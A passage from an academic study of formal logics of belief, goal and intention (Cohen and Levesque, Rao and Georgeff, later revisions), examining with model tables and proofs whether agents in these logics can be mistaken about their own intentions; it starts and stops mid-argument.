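| v1 | v1, v2 | v2 | True |
| v2 | v1, v2 | v2 | False |

Belief satisfies KD45, as before, and every world that fits Anna's goals also fits her beliefs, so realism holds. At w, Anna has the goal p but believes that she has the goal ¬p, because ¬p is her goal at both v1 and v2.

She is mistaken about her achievement goals in the same way. On Monday she has neither accepted nor declined on any of the three courses, and she knows it. At w she therefore has the achievement goal of accepting but doesn't believe that she has it. She also falsely believes that she has the achievement goal of declining.

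An extra assumption that agents know their goals would exclude this model, but neither Creel's table of axioms nor Meyer and colleagues' list of constraints on the models contains one. Creel does list the assumptions that an agent knows which primitive actions it has done and always has an opinion about whether a given action of its own comes next. Anna can satisfy both if she does the same things on v1 and v2 until Friday and knows by then which answer she is about to give. Introspection of goals therefore does not follow from the constraints Creel gives. He leaves out some portions of the theory to save space, however, so Cohen and Levesque may have made a further assumption about goals.

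This counts against Creel's remark that an agent will obviously be competent about its achievement goals. In the theory, an agent is competent about a statement if it believes the statement only when the statement is true. Applied to goals, competence is accuracy, and Anna lacks it because she wrongly believes that she has the goal of declining. An achievement goal consists of a goal and a belief. The agent cannot be wrong about having the belief, so Creel's claim holds for that part, but competence about the goal needs an axiom.

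Realism does guarantee self-knowledge for one group of goals. Suppose Anna believes before dawn that the sun will rise later. By realism, she has the goal that it rise later, and this is an achievement goal because she believes the sun isn't up yet. By axiom 4, she believes that she believes it will rise. Realism is true at every world, so she also believes that she has the goal. So the goals she is certain to know about are ones she has only because she expects something to happen anyway.

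### A clause about the future

Even an agent with perfect knowledge of its present goals can be wrong about its persistent goals. The last clause of the definition depends on when the agent will actually drop the goal, and nothing requires the agent to predict this correctly.

Suppose that on 1 March Anna has the goal of sitting a Portuguese exam on 30 June. There are three courses of events:

- *Persists:* She keeps studying and sits the exam.
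- *Quits:* On 20 April she loses interest, and she never sits the exam.
- *Pushed:* On 20 April she loses interest, but her employer has entered her for the exam and she sits it after all.

On *Persists*, from 20 April, her beliefs and her goals each fit only *Persists*. On *Quits* and *Pushed*, from 20 April until the day of the exam, her beliefs and her goals each fit both of those courses, so she thinks she may still end up sitting the exam and no longer cares whether she does. On the day of the exam, she knows which course she is on. At every moment, her goals are the same on all the courses that fit her beliefs, so she always knows what her goals are.

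The first case is a false self-ascription, in which *Quits* is the actual course and both relations lead on 1 March only to *Persists*. On that day Anna has the goal of sitting the exam, knows that she has it, and expects to keep it until she has sat the exam. She therefore believes that she intends to sit it. But on 20 April she drops the goal while believing neither that she has sat the exam nor that she never will. The last clause is therefore already false of her on 1 March, so she did not intend to sit the exam when she sincerely said that she did.

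For the unnoticed intention, let *Persists* be the actual course. On 1 March Anna's beliefs lead to *Quits* and *Pushed*, and her goals lead only to *Pushed*. She has given up four language courses and is sure she will lose interest in this one, although she would like to sit the exam and thinks she might. If someone asks whether she is committed to it, she says no. But she keeps studying until 30 June. By the definition, she had the intention on 1 March and believed that she lacked it.

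Creel notes that the agent need not be aware of the clause about giving up, and so "may misapprehend its own commitments". He adds that, in theory, the commitments would still help to motivate action even if the agent's beliefs misrepresented them. That is plausible for the goal, which Anna already has on 1 March and which can motivate her to go to class that evening. It is less plausible for the clause about giving up, since what she does on 20 April cannot motivate her seven weeks earlier.

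The clause also makes the mistake peculiar. The smoker's conduct already counted against his claim when he made it. In the exam case, however, two people could have the same goals and beliefs on 1 March, attend the same classes for seven weeks and differ only from 20 April. Under the definition, one of them intended in March to sit the exam and the other did not. A friend who knew everything about their states of mind in March still couldn't tell which of them had the intention.

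The clause also does not measure how firmly someone is committed. Suppose Anna would have lost interest on 20 April, but the examiners bring the exam forward to 10 April and she sits it. She kept her goal until she believed she had achieved it, so she had a persistent goal all along. Bratman's idea that an intention resists reconsideration concerns what would happen if reasons to reconsider came up, whereas the clause covers only what does happen.

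### Helmut Kohl on Mount Everest

Munindar Singh attacked the theory in 1992, and one of his objections turns on this clause. It concerns a theorem that Cohen and Levesque call "From persistence to eventualities". As Creel reports it, the theorem has three premises. The agent has φ as a persistent goal, it is always competent about φ, and it does not come to believe that φ will never happen before it drops the goal. The conclusion is that φ will eventually be true. The proof also uses an assumption called No infinite persistence, that an agent does not pursue any goal for ever:

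1. By No infinite persistence, the agent will at some point stop having the goal.
2. By the last clause of P-GOAL, it will by then have believed φ, or have believed that φ will never be true.
3. The third premise rules out the belief that φ will never be true, so at some point the agent believes φ.
4. Since it is competent about φ, φ is true at that point.

Singh lets φ be the statement that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. He says he can easily have φ as a persistent goal, never believe that Kohl won't make it, and always be competent about whether Kohl is there. By the theorem, Kohl will then get to the top, even if neither he nor Singh tries. Singh concludes that the theorem's requirements on the agent are too weak to establish a substantial fact about the world.

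The same proof also bears on self-knowledge. By contraposition, if Kohl never reaches the summit and the other premises hold, then Singh doesn't have the persistent goal, even if he sincerely believes that he does. He cannot "easily" have it, because having it depends partly on future events. This explains how the theorem can be valid, but it doesn't answer the objection, because it is still strange that whether Singh is committed to something should depend on what Kohl does, when Kohl doesn't know about the commitment.

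### When "I intend" does not mean INTEND

Another of Singh's objections shows how an observer can misread a sincere answer. A lumberjack has just made one cut in a tree and is about to make the same kind of cut again. She knows that she has just done this action and that she believed beforehand that she was about to do it. A persistent goal requires the belief that its object is not yet true, so she cannot have INTEND1 towards the action. She also believes that she lacks INTEND1, because she knows that she does not have the belief it requires. Yet if someone asks, she will say "I intend to make another cut". An observer who records her answer as BEL(INTEND1 a) will conclude that she has falsely ascribed an intention to herself, but she has made no mistake, because her English sentence expresses something that the formula does not capture.

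The definition can also count something as an intention when it isn't one. Herzig and Lorini, who state the definition roughly, object that it requires no causal connection between the agent's action and the result. If someone finishes breakfast immediately before sunrise, as she expected to, she can satisfy their version of the definition for intending that the sun be up, though she would deny intending that. The observer would then attribute to her an intention she hasn't noticed, and the definition would again be at fault.

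### A specification for designers

One defence of the theory is that its agents never have to apply it to themselves. Creel says that Cohen and Levesque meant it as a specification for designing artificial agents, not as a logic for agents to use in reasoning about their own or others' states of mind. Creel concludes that nobody need worry whether it models people's intentional states.

The clause about the future is much less strange for a designer. She can write a program that deletes a goal only when the program believes the goal has been achieved or believes it is impossible. If the program works as written, the clause holds on every run, and she can know on 1 March that it will. The program needs no beliefs about its own commitments, so Anna's two mistakes do not arise.

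But the abstract of the 1990 paper describes the principles as specifications for artificial agents that also "approximate a theory of human action". People have beliefs about their intentions, and a theory of human action has to allow for them. The theory's applications also raise some doubt about the defence. Creel mentions that the theory became a basis for accounts of joint intention and of speech acts, and that Milind Tambe's system for teams of agents, STEAM, draws on it. Members of a team need accurate reports of one another's commitments, and the theory does not guarantee them.

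### What later versions change

Creel's later paper with Menzel and Ioerger, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), has the same title as the thesis and replaces the definition of intending an action. In this paper, an agent strongly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action with a certain outcome and believes that it is now about to do the action with that outcome. This handles the lumberjack case, since her next cut will be deeper than her last. Weak intention requires the persistent goal but not the belief.

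The belief that Creel and colleagues add is about the action, so it doesn't give the agent self-knowledge. An agent with a strong intention believes that the action will happen and knows that it believes this. It can still be wrong about whether it has the persistent goal, for the same two reasons as before: the relation for goals, which they rename choice, only has to be serial (each world must have at least one accessible world), and the clause about giving up remains. They also add an assumption against endless procrastination to block the case of Helmut Kohl. This assumption makes agents eventually act on certain commitments, but it doesn't make them aware of those commitments now.

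A group in Toulouse went further. Creel and colleagues describe a revision by Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin, published in 2004, as a simplified propositional logic that is sound and complete and that defines intentions without reference to actions. Herzig and Lorini's course of 2009 continues this work and gives choice the full set of KD45 axioms. With realism, those axioms are enough for accuracy about choices:

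1. Suppose that the agent believes it has chosen φ.
2. By realism, what it believes is also true on all the courses it has chosen, so it has chosen that it has chosen φ.
3. If it had not in fact chosen φ, then by axiom 5 for choice it would have chosen that it has not chosen φ.
4. By axiom D for choice, it cannot have made both choices. So it has chosen φ.

An agent can still make a choice without believing that she has made it. If we change the table for Anna so that goals lead from v1 to v1 instead of to v2, choice now satisfies KD45 and realism still holds. At w she has chosen to accept, but v2 also fits her beliefs, and at v2 she has chosen to decline, so at w she doesn't believe that she has chosen to accept. Herzig and Lorini exclude this case with two further axioms, positive and negative introspection of choice.

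They also change the achievement goal. In the original definition, an agent can have the goal that φ be true and that it not believe φ. For example, someone might want her friends to gather in her flat without her knowing. She can never believe that this has happened, because she would have to believe both that they are there and that she doesn't believe it, which KD45 forbids. Success therefore never gives her a reason to drop the goal. Herzig and Lorini replace the goal that φ be true with the goal of coming to believe φ, and the belief that φ is false with the absence of a belief that φ is true. Every part of an achievement goal is now a belief, the absence of a belief, or a choice. The agent is right about all of these, so it is right about its achievement goals. Creel's claim of competence therefore holds in this logic.

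Herzig and Lorini list the collapse of intending something into believing that one intends it as derivable, but it does not follow from the definition of intention just before it, which still contains a persistent goal. In the exam example, Anna always knows her choices but can be wrong about whether she will keep them, so both of her mistakes remain possible.

The equivalence does follow from the definition at the end of Herzig and Lorini's course, on which an agent intends φ if φ is an achievement goal of its own and it believes that others, nature included, will not bring φ about. The definition no longer refers to when the agent will give up. Persistence is instead a theorem: after any event that the agent's choices allowed for, it either believes φ or still has the goal. Only an event that its choices excluded can make it drop the goal before it believes φ. So if Anna gives up on 20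 April because of such an event, she did intend in March to sit the exam, and she was right to say so. Herzig and Lorini secure self-knowledge partly by adding axioms and partly by no longer defining present intention in terms of the agent's later conduct.

In *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, Cao (2025) stipulates that agents have self-knowledge. The logic has branching time and separate operators for belief, preference and intention. Cao interprets intention with neighbourhood models, which Chellas calls minimal models. Intending φ requires preferring φ, believing that φ is not yet true, and believing that some possible future leads to φ. No condition on the models concerns how long an intention lasts.

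Four axioms make the agent right about what it intends: positive introspection, negative introspection and the converse of each. The converses are redundant because the proof of the collapse already derives them. Cao adopts the same four axioms for preference, so the agent cannot be wrong about what it prefers either.

Another of Cao's axioms limits self-knowledge in a different way. An agent that intends φ and believes that φ and ψ are equivalent also intends ψ. The dental patient knows that a 50% chance of saving his teeth is also a 50% chance of losing them, so in Cao's logic he intends both and believes that he intends both. A patient who sincerely denied the second intention would not be an agent of the kind this logic describes.

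## Rao and Georgeff's logic of 1991

In their 1991 logic, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff take intention as primitive rather than defining it from other attitudes. INTEND has its own accessibility relation, and separate axioms describe how long an agent keeps its intentions. Another axiom, AI4, is positive introspection of intention, which says that an agent who intends something believes that it intends it: INTEND φ → BEL(INTEND φ). This axiom rules out the woman who is settled on leaving without knowing it, but the logic still allows the smoker who wrongly believes that he intends to quit.

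### Trees of options

Rao and Georgeff take a world to be a tree, with a single past and a future that may branch at any moment, whereas a world in Cohen and Levesque's logic has only one future. The branches represent the courses of action open to the agent, and differences between trees represent the agent's uncertainty about the facts. Suppose Anna can accept or decline the job in Lisbon and doesn't know whether the firm will pay her moving costs. Two trees fit her beliefs, one in which the firm pays and one in which it doesn't. Each tree has a branch on which she accepts and a branch on which she declines.

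In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) show how to obtain such worlds from an ordinary decision tree, which has chance nodes as well as choice nodes. They remove each chance node and make a separate copy of the tree for each of its outcomes, until only choices are left in every copy. The probabilities of the outcomes then go into the belief relation and the payoffs into the desire relation, which replaces the 1991 paper's goal relation. The intention relation leads to trees that contain only the best courses of action.

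The logic needs a few expressions for branches and events:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
| optional ψ | ψ is true on at least one branch from here. |
| inevitable ψ | ψ is true on every branch from here. |
| done(e) | The agent has just performed the primitive action e, successfully or not. |
| does(e) | On every branch, the agent performs e next, successfully or not. |

Optional ◇φ means that some branch leads to φ, and inevitable ◇φ means that every branch does. The truth conditions of BEL, GOAL and INTEND have the familiar form, except that they apply to a tree at a given moment. Belief obeys KD45. Goals and intentions must be consistent and closed under implication, but they have no axiom corresponding to 4 or 5.

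### Strong realism

A sub-world is a tree with some of its branches removed. At each remaining moment, the same facts hold as in the full tree, and the same worlds fit the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Strong realism requires every tree that fits the agent's beliefs to have a sub-world among the trees that fit its goals, a condition Rao and Georgeff label CI1. A parallel condition, CI2, requires every tree that fits the agent's goals to have a sub-world among the trees that fit its intentions. The agent thus moves from belief to goal by selecting the futures it wants, and from goal to intention by committing to some of them.

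Under strong realism, an agent believes that the options it aims at are available. Suppose every tree that fits Anna's goals has a branch on which she accepts the job. Each tree that fits her beliefs contains one of those goal trees, so it has such a branch too. Anna therefore believes that accepting is an option, but she need not believe that she will.

Cohen and Levesque's realism works in the opposite direction, turning every belief into a goal. Strong realism avoids this because it allows extra goal trees and intention trees that aren't sub-worlds of any world the agent believes possible. Rao and Georgeff use such trees to model a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and is certain that fillings always hurt. Their diagram has one tree that fits her beliefs, b1, and two that fit her intentions, i1 and i2. Tree i1 is a sub-world of b1, so fillings hurt there too. Tree i2 is not, and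 in it she can have the filling without the pain. Since pain does not occur in every tree that fits her intentions, she doesn't intend it, even though she expects it.

### The eight axioms

In the first two axioms, α stands for a formula that may include claims that something is an option, but may include claims that something is inevitable only inside BEL, GOAL or INTEND.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
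|---|---|---|
| AI1 | GOAL α → BEL α | If the agent has an option as a goal, it believes that the option exists. |
| AI2 | INTEND α → GOAL α | If the agent intends an option, it has that option as a goal. |
| AI3 | INTEND(does(e)) → does(e) | If the agent intends to perform a primitive action next, it performs or at least attempts it. |
| AI4 | INTEND φ → BEL(INTEND φ) | If the agent intends something, it believes that it does. |
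| AI5 | GOAL φ → BEL(GOAL φ) | If the agent has a goal, it believes that it does. |
| AI6 | INTEND φ → GOAL(INTEND φ) | If the agent intends something, it has the goal of intending it. |
| AI7 | done(e) → BEL(done(e)) | If the agent has just performed a primitive action, it believes that it has. |
| AI8 | INTEND φ → inevitable ◇¬INTEND φ | The agent eventually gives up every intention. |

Taken literally, AI8 conflicts with necessitation, under which the agent never gives up its intentions towards valid formulas. Rao and Georgeff mention that one could restrict AI8 to formulas about actions, but their reason is that an agent may intend to maintain some state forever. If the restriction leaves only formulas such as does(e), it also removes the conflict.

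AI4 is redundant because it follows from AI6 and AI1. By AI6, an agent that intends φ has the goal of intending φ. INTEND φ contains no claim of inevitability outside the operator, so AI1 applies to it, and the agent believes that it intends φ. This works because a goal tree that is a sub-world of a belief tree agrees with it about the present, including what the agent intends. In their survey, Meyer and colleagues simplify the definition of a sub-world to compare only the branches of the two trees, so strong realism in their version no longer guarantees this agreement.

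The same instance of AI1, GOAL(INTEND φ) → BEL(INTEND φ), has an odd consequence for the smoker. Suppose he wants to have, right now, a real intention to quit. If the logic counts this as one of his goals, then he believes that he already intends to quit, whether or not he does. He can, however, have the goal of forming the intention later without believing that he has it now.

### What AI4 excludes and what it allows

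AI4 rules out unnoticed intentions. Either negative introspection or accuracy would rule out false self-ascriptions, but neither is among the eight axioms, and a model with two worlds shows that neither follows from them. At noon on Friday, the form for accepting the job is open on Anna's screen. She does nothing in world w and clicks "accept" in world v. Neither world's time tree branches, and nothing further happens in either.

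| World | Next event | Belief leads to | Goals lead to | Intention leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | None | v | v | w, v |
| v | Anna clicks "accept". | v | v | v |

At w Anna does not intend to click, because w is one of the worlds that fit her intentions and she does not click there. At v she does intend to click. Since v is the only world that fits her beliefs, she falsely believes at w that she intends to click.

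Strong realism holds because v is a sub-world of itself. AI4 holds because v is the only world that fits her intentions at v, and it also fits them at w, so she intends at v whatever she intends at w. AI5 and AI6 hold in the same way. AI3 holds because v is the only world where she intends to click, and she does click there. If all three relations lead only to v from the next moment on, AI7 also holds, as does AI8 restricted to intentions of the form does(e). All eight axioms therefore allow a false self-ascription.

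Under AI4, an agent can mistakenly believe that it has an intention when it has settled on nothing, as the smoker does, but not when it has settled on the opposite. In an earlier model, Anna intended to accept the job while believing that she intended to decline it. AI4 would require her to believe also that she intended to accept it. She would then believe that she had contradictory intentions, which the logic rules out.

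The collapse that Rao and Georgeff consider would turn AI4, AI5 and AI6 into equivalences. Intending φ, believing that one intends φ and having the goal of intending φ would then be equivalent, and so would having φ as a goal and believing that one has φ as a goal. This would exclude Anna's mistake, but it would also mean that the smoker would intend to quit if he had the goal of intending to quit. Strengthening AI4 alone would have the same result, since AI1 leads from the goal of intending φ to the belief that one intends φ, and the strengthened AI4 leads from that belief to the intention.

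### The condition printed with AI4

Rao and Georgeff pair AI4 with CI4, a condition on the accessibility relations that is meant to make the axiom true in every model. They state CI4 in symbols and then explain what it requires in their diagram. The two differ, and neither gives the condition AI4 requires. As before, let B(w) and I(w) be the sets of worlds that fit the agent's beliefs and intentions at w, but now at a given moment.

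| Version of CI4 | Condition for every v in B(w) | Formula it secures |
|---|---|---|
| The printed symbols | I(w) ⊆ B(v) | BEL φ → INTEND φ |
| The explanation of the diagram | I(w) ⊆ I(v) | ¬INTEND φ → BEL(¬INTEND φ) |
| The condition AI4 needs | I(v) ⊆ I(w) | INTEND φ → BEL(INTEND φ) |

The condition is probably misprinted. In KD45, B(v) is the same set as B(w) whenever v is in B(w), so the printed condition amounts to I(w) ⊆ B(w). Every world that fits the agent's intentions would then fit its beliefs, and the agent would intend everything it believed, so the dental patient would intend the pain. The condition also fails in Rao and Georgeff's diagram. The only tree that fits the patient's beliefs there is b1, so i1 and i2 would both have to be identical to b1, but i1 has fewer branches.

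The explanation uses the intention relation where the symbols use the belief relation. It requires that "b1 be I-related to i1 and i2", so a world that fits the agent's beliefs must be related by intention to every world that fits its actual intentions. This is the condition for negative introspection.

This allows the wrong mismatch between an agent's intentions and its beliefs about them. Under AI4, an agent can believe it has an intention that it lacks, but it can't have an intention without believing that it does. Under the condition in the explanation, an agent can have an intention without believing that it does, but it can't falsely believe it has one, because negative introspection rules this out when beliefs are consistent.

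A model with three worlds confirms that neither version guarantees AI4. This time, Anna is about to accept the job. Worlds w and a each have a single branch, on which she accepts. World v also has a branch on which she declines.

| World | Branches | Belief and goals lead to | Intention leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Accept | v, a | a |
| v | Accept, decline | v, a | v, a |
| a | Accept | v, a | v, a |

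The tree a is v with one branch removed, and all three relations lead from it to the same worlds as from v, so a is a sub-world of v. Strong realism holds, and both versions of CI4 hold because a belongs to every set in the table. At w Anna intends that she will inevitably accept, because that is true in a. At v and a she has no such intention, because v fits her intentions there and in v she can still decline. Both v and a fit her beliefs at w, so she believes that she does not intend to accept. She has an unnoticed intention, which AI4 is supposed to exclude. After she has answered, all three relations can lead only to v, and both versions of CI4 still hold.

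One could read the explanation more generously, as requiring b1 to lead by intention to i1 and i2 and nothing else. Then I(v) and I(w) would be equal, and AI4 would hold. But negative introspection would hold too, so an agent would intend exactly what it believed it intended. The equivalence that Rao and Georgeff offer as an optional strengthening of AI4 would already be part of the logic.

Replacing CI4 with the condition for positive introspection, I(v) ⊆ I(w), corrects the error. The conditions for AI5 and AI6 need the same correction. As printed, the condition for AI5 requires every world that fits the agent's goals to fit its beliefs, which is the realism of Cohen and Levesque that Rao and Georgeff set out to avoid.

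The slip affects their claim that an agent can believe something without intending it, because the claim relies on worlds that the printed conditions exclude. It does not affect their theorems about commitment, because the proofs use the axioms rather than these conditions.

All this concerns a technical note of February 1991, the preprint of Rao and Georgeff's conference paper of that year (Rao and Georgeff 1991). The survey by Meyer and colleagues repeats AI4 but gives conditions only for AI1 and AI2. *BDI Agents* (1995) contains neither AI4 nor CI4. In it, Rao and Georgeff deny that any one set of axioms must be right for all interesting agents, and propose a family of logics from which a designer chooses. The preprint leaves completeness aside, but *Decision procedures for BDI logics* (Rao and Georgeff 1998) provides sound and complete axiomatisations for such a family. The axioms of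 a sound system hold in all its models, so a sound system with AI4 as an axiom would need a condition that makes AI4 hold.

### An agent that wrongly expects to act

Under axiom AI3, an agent that intends to perform a primitive action next does perform it, although the environment determines whether the action succeeds. Meyer and colleagues find the axiom rather strict, since an agent might reasonably postpone what it intends. The axiom does not apply to intentions about more distant or complex matters, such as giving up smoking, and it allows the agent to do things it does not intend.

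The definition of does(e) makes the axiom even stricter, because does(e) is true only if e comes next on every branch. If Anna could still click either "accept" or "decline", neither does(accept) nor does(decline) would be true, and by AI3 she could not intend either. Rao and Georgeff accept that an agent with a choice of actions can't act intentionally until it has deliberated and chosen one, and they suggest treating deliberation as an action that the agent can choose.

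The agent also believes AI3, because it believes every theorem. This has an effect on false self-ascription:

1. Suppose that the agent believes it intends to do e: BEL(INTEND(does(e))).
2. It believes AI3: BEL(INTEND(does(e)) → does(e)).
3. By axiom K, it believes that it will do e: BEL(does(e)).

The proof never uses the assumption that the agent has the intention. At noon on Friday, in the two-world model, Anna believes that she is about to click "accept" because she believes that she intends to. But AI3 makes an agent act only if she actually has the intention. Anna doesn't have it, so she does nothing.

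If an observer asks Anna just before noon whether she intends to accept, she will say yes. If he then asks whether she is going to accept, she will say yes again. The agreement between her answers is no evidence that either is true, because she infers the second from the first. Watching what she does is a better test. If she does not perform the action next, by AI3 she did not intend to perform it next. If she does perform it, he still can't conclude that she intended to, because the converse of AI3 is not an axiom.

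If the agent has the intention, the belief in step 1 follows from AI4, so INTEND(does(e)) → BEL(does(e)) is a theorem. Rao and Georgeff conclude from AI1 and AI2 only the weaker claim that the agent believes doing e is an option. But their axioms make the logic cognitivist about the very next action, since an agent who intends that action believes that she will at least attempt it. The forgetful man who intends to post his bills on the way to work is not a counterexample, because the attempt he doubts he will make comes later than his next action.

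AI7 then determines what the agent notices. If Anna clicks and the website rejects her click, done(accept) is still true, so by AI7 she believes that she has clicked, though she need not know whether it worked. If she shuts her laptop instead, by AI7 she believes that she has shut it. She can then infer that she did not click, because only one primitive event can lead from one moment to the next.

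If Anna does nothing, there is no event for AI7 to apply to. The logic has no axiom ¬done(e) → BEL(¬done(e)), which would make an agent aware of what it had left undone. In the two-world model, v is still the only world that fits Anna's beliefs just after noon, and in v she has clicked, so she believes that she has accepted the job. This belief is false, as were her earlier beliefs about what she intended and what she would do.

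### Three strategies of commitment

The axioms so far hardly constrain how long an agent keeps an intention. AI8 requires only that the agent eventually give the intention up. Rao and Georgeff add one of three further axioms, depending on the kind of agent they want to describe. Each concerns an intention that φ inevitably come about, INTEND(inevitable ◇φ).

| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until |
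|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ. |
| Single-minded | it believes φ or no longer believes that φ is an option. |
| Open-minded | it believes φ or no longer has the option of φ as a goal. |

In the exam example, Anna's goal in March was to sit a Portuguese exam in June, but she lost interest in April. Cohen and Levesque's definition implied that she had not intended to sit it. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows that she did intend to sit it and, being open-minded, gave up the intention when the exam was no longer her goal. By AI4, she was also right in March when she said that she intended to sit it. But if the single-minded axiom were true of her, their logic would also imply that she had not intended to sit the exam, because in April she still believed that sitting it was an option.

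The strategies also cover branches that the agent never takes, because the axioms require the agent to keep the intention on every branch. Cohen and Levesque's clause was satisfied if the examiners happened to move the exam to a date before Anna lost interest. Under Rao and Georgeff's axioms, Anna is not single-minded, whichever branch she takes, if the actual tree has a branch on which the exam stays in June and she gives up in April while still believing that she could sit it. This requirement is closer than Cohen and Levesque's clause to Bratman's idea that an intention resists reconsideration.

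In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff explain why commitment applies to intentions. An agent has no direct control over its beliefs and desires, so it can't adopt a policy of keeping them, but it can choose what to do with its intentions. Their example is OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. One of its agents works out the best landing order and an arrival time for each aircraft. It stays committed to that schedule until it believes that all the aircraft have landed in that order, or no longer believes that the next one can arrive on time. A change in the wind alone doesn't make it recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to.

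None of these conditions involves a belief about having the intention. The landing agent checks its beliefs about aircraft and arrival times, but it does not need to check whether it believes it has a schedule. The strategies would therefore work the same way without the axioms that give the agent knowledge of its intentions. The woman at the firm could be single-minded about leaving while denying that she intended to leave, and she would give up the intention only once she believed she had left or no longer believed she could.

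AI4 requires the belief to last as long as the intention. Suppose a single-minded agent intends to leave, has not left and still believes that leaving is an option. Her sister cannot convince her that she does not intend to leave. If she stopped believing that she intended to leave, then by AI4 she would no longer intend to, and the single-minded axiom does not allow her to drop the intention yet.

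If the smoker falsely believes that he intends to quit, the commitment strategies do not require him to keep anything, and that belief may last for years or disappear overnight. But he also believes the axioms of commitment, so he expects to behave like someone who has the intention. Rao and Georgeff prove INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL φ for a blindly committed agent. Such an agent keeps the intention until it believes φ, and by AI8 it cannot keep the intention forever. If this theorem holds of the smoker, he believes it, so he is sure that he will one day believe he has quit.

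Rao and Georgeff point out that the theorem does not use AI3, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts intentionally. This resembles Singh's complaint about Helmut Kohl and Mount Everest. Rao and Georgeff therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and does not forget, after an action, what it had expected the action to achieve. Such an agent will come to believe that it has succeeded. It also believes this theorem, so it knows that success depends on its continuing to act as it intends. It has no reason to drop an intention merely because it expects to succeed.

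To conclude that φ will actually come about, Rao and Georgeff assume that the agent is competent, meaning that BEL φ → φ holds for every φ. They recognise that real agents can seldom meet this standard. Applied to the formula INTEND φ, competence is accuracy about intention, so a competent agent never falsely believes that it intends something. Together with AI4, this gives the collapse. Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatically committed agent with one that is competent and single-minded. On that reading, the fanatic is always right about what it intends, but Cohen and Levesque's definition does not guarantee this.

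Rao and Georgeff suggest weaker forms of competence, one of which covers only beliefs about primitive actions. An agent with this competence can still believe falsely that it intends to do e. As before, it then believes that it will do e, and this belief now has to be true. So the agent does e without intending to, and an observer who takes the action to confirm what the agent said about its intention is mistaken.

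## Logics in which the agent is never wrong about its intentions

Two logics for agents that work together adopt both kinds of introspection, which makes INTEND φ and BEL(INTEND φ) equivalent. One describes teams, and the other defines the meaning of messages in an industry standard. Neither can describe the woman who is settled on leaving or the smoker. But in both logics an agent can be wrong about another agent's intentions.

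### A logic of teamwork

*Collective Intentions* (Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge, 2002) sets out what the members of a group must intend and believe for the group to be a team. The subscript in BEL_i and INTEND_i indicates the agent (INTEND is INT in the paper). Belief obeys KD45, and each agent's intentions are consistent and closed under entailment. Two axioms connect an agent's intentions with its beliefs about them.

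| Axiom | In symbols | Condition for every v in B_i(w) |
|---|---|---|
| A7, positive introspection | INTEND_i φ → BEL_i(INTEND_i φ) | I_i(v) ⊆ I_i(w) |
| A8, negative introspection | ¬INTEND_i φ → BEL_i(¬INTEND_i φ) | I_i(w) ⊆ I_i(v) |

These conditions match their axioms, unlike the condition Rao and Georgeff printed for positive introspection. Accuracy follows from A8 and the consistency of belief, so it doesn't need its own axiom. Together with A7, it makes intending something equivalent to believing that one intends it.

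The logic has the same two axioms for goals. Goals may conflict, because Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge want to let an agent pursue inconsistent objectives before it chooses among them. But goals are also closed under entailment, so an agent with two contradictory goals has every formula as a goal, and by introspection it believes that it has each of these goals. This doesn't happen with intentions, because they must be consistent.

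### Mutual and collective intention

The definitions for a team build on what its members intend and believe individually.

| Expression | Equivalent to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| E-INT φ | INTEND_i φ for every member i | Everyone intends φ. |
| M-INT φ | E-INT(φ ∧ M-INT φ) | The team has a mutual intention that φ. |
| C-BEL φ | Everyone believes φ ∧ C-BEL φ. | The team has a collective belief that φ. |
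| C-INT φ | M-INT φ ∧ C-BEL(M-INT φ) | The team has a collective intention that φ. |

Mutual intention appears on both sides of the second line, axiom M2. When a team mutually intends φ, everyone in it intends φ, everyone intends that everyone intends φ, and so on. In a model, this means that φ is true at every world reachable in one or more steps along the members' intention relations. Collective belief has the same structure.

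Rao, Georgeff and Elizabeth Sonenberg proposed a simpler definition, which requires only that everyone in the group intend φ and that the group collectively believe this. Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge object with an example from Bratman. Two people each intend that they go to New York together, and both know it, but one plans to kidnap the other. The simpler definition counts this as a joint intention, but mutual intention excludes it because the kidnapper does not intend that his victim intend to go.

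Their earlier definition had only two levels of intention, and an example with three rival violinists shows why that was too few. A concert needs two soloists. Each violinist intends that the concert take place and wants the other two to want it too, as long as she is one of the pair. But the first does not intend that the second should want the third as a partner. The violinists therefore meet the two-level condition but form three competing pairs instead of a team. Larger groups provide counterexamples to any fixed number of levels, although some finite number is enough for any one group.

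### Two violinists

Dunin-Kȩplicz and Verbrugge also describe two violinists, here Ada and Ben, who studied together and have long thought of giving a concert. Let φ be the statement that they play the solo parts of Bach's Double Concerto together. Each comes to intend φ, they talk about it, and they begin to practise. They now have a mutual intention and, because they talked about it, a collective belief that they have it, so they have a collective intention.

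Suppose Ben gives up the plan one night and hasn't yet told Ada. World w is actual, and v is the world as Ada believes it to be. The concert takes place in f but not in n.

| World | Ada's beliefs lead to | Ben's beliefs lead to | Ada's intentions lead to | Ben's intentions lead to | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | v | w | f | f, n | False |
| v | v | v | f | f | False |
| f | f | f | f | f | True |
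| n | n | n | n | n | False |

Both agents satisfy A7 and A8, since the worlds that fit an agent's intentions are the same at w as at every world that fits its beliefs there. At w, Ada intends φ and believes that she does. Because n fits Ben's intentions, he does not intend φ, and he believes that he doesn't. But v is the only world that fits Ada's beliefs, and at v Ben intends φ. So at w, BEL_Ada(INTEND_Ben φ) is true even though INTEND_Ben φ is false.

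The opposite mistake is also possible. If Ben's intentions lead from w only to f and from v to both f and n, he intends to play but Ada believes he doesn't. Each is certain and right about one half of the plan and needs evidence about the other half.

Part of Ada's reasoning about Ben becomes simpler, because she never has to consider whether he knows what he intends. The axioms hold at every world that fits her beliefs, so she believes that Ben intends φ exactly when she believes that he believes he intends it.

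### A shared belief that cannot be false

At w Ada is wrong about the team as well as about Ben. At v the two have a collective intention, so she believes that they have one, but at w they do not even have a mutual intention. She can make this mistake only because Ben doesn't share it:

1. Suppose that every member i believes that the team has a mutual intention: BEL_i(M-INT φ).
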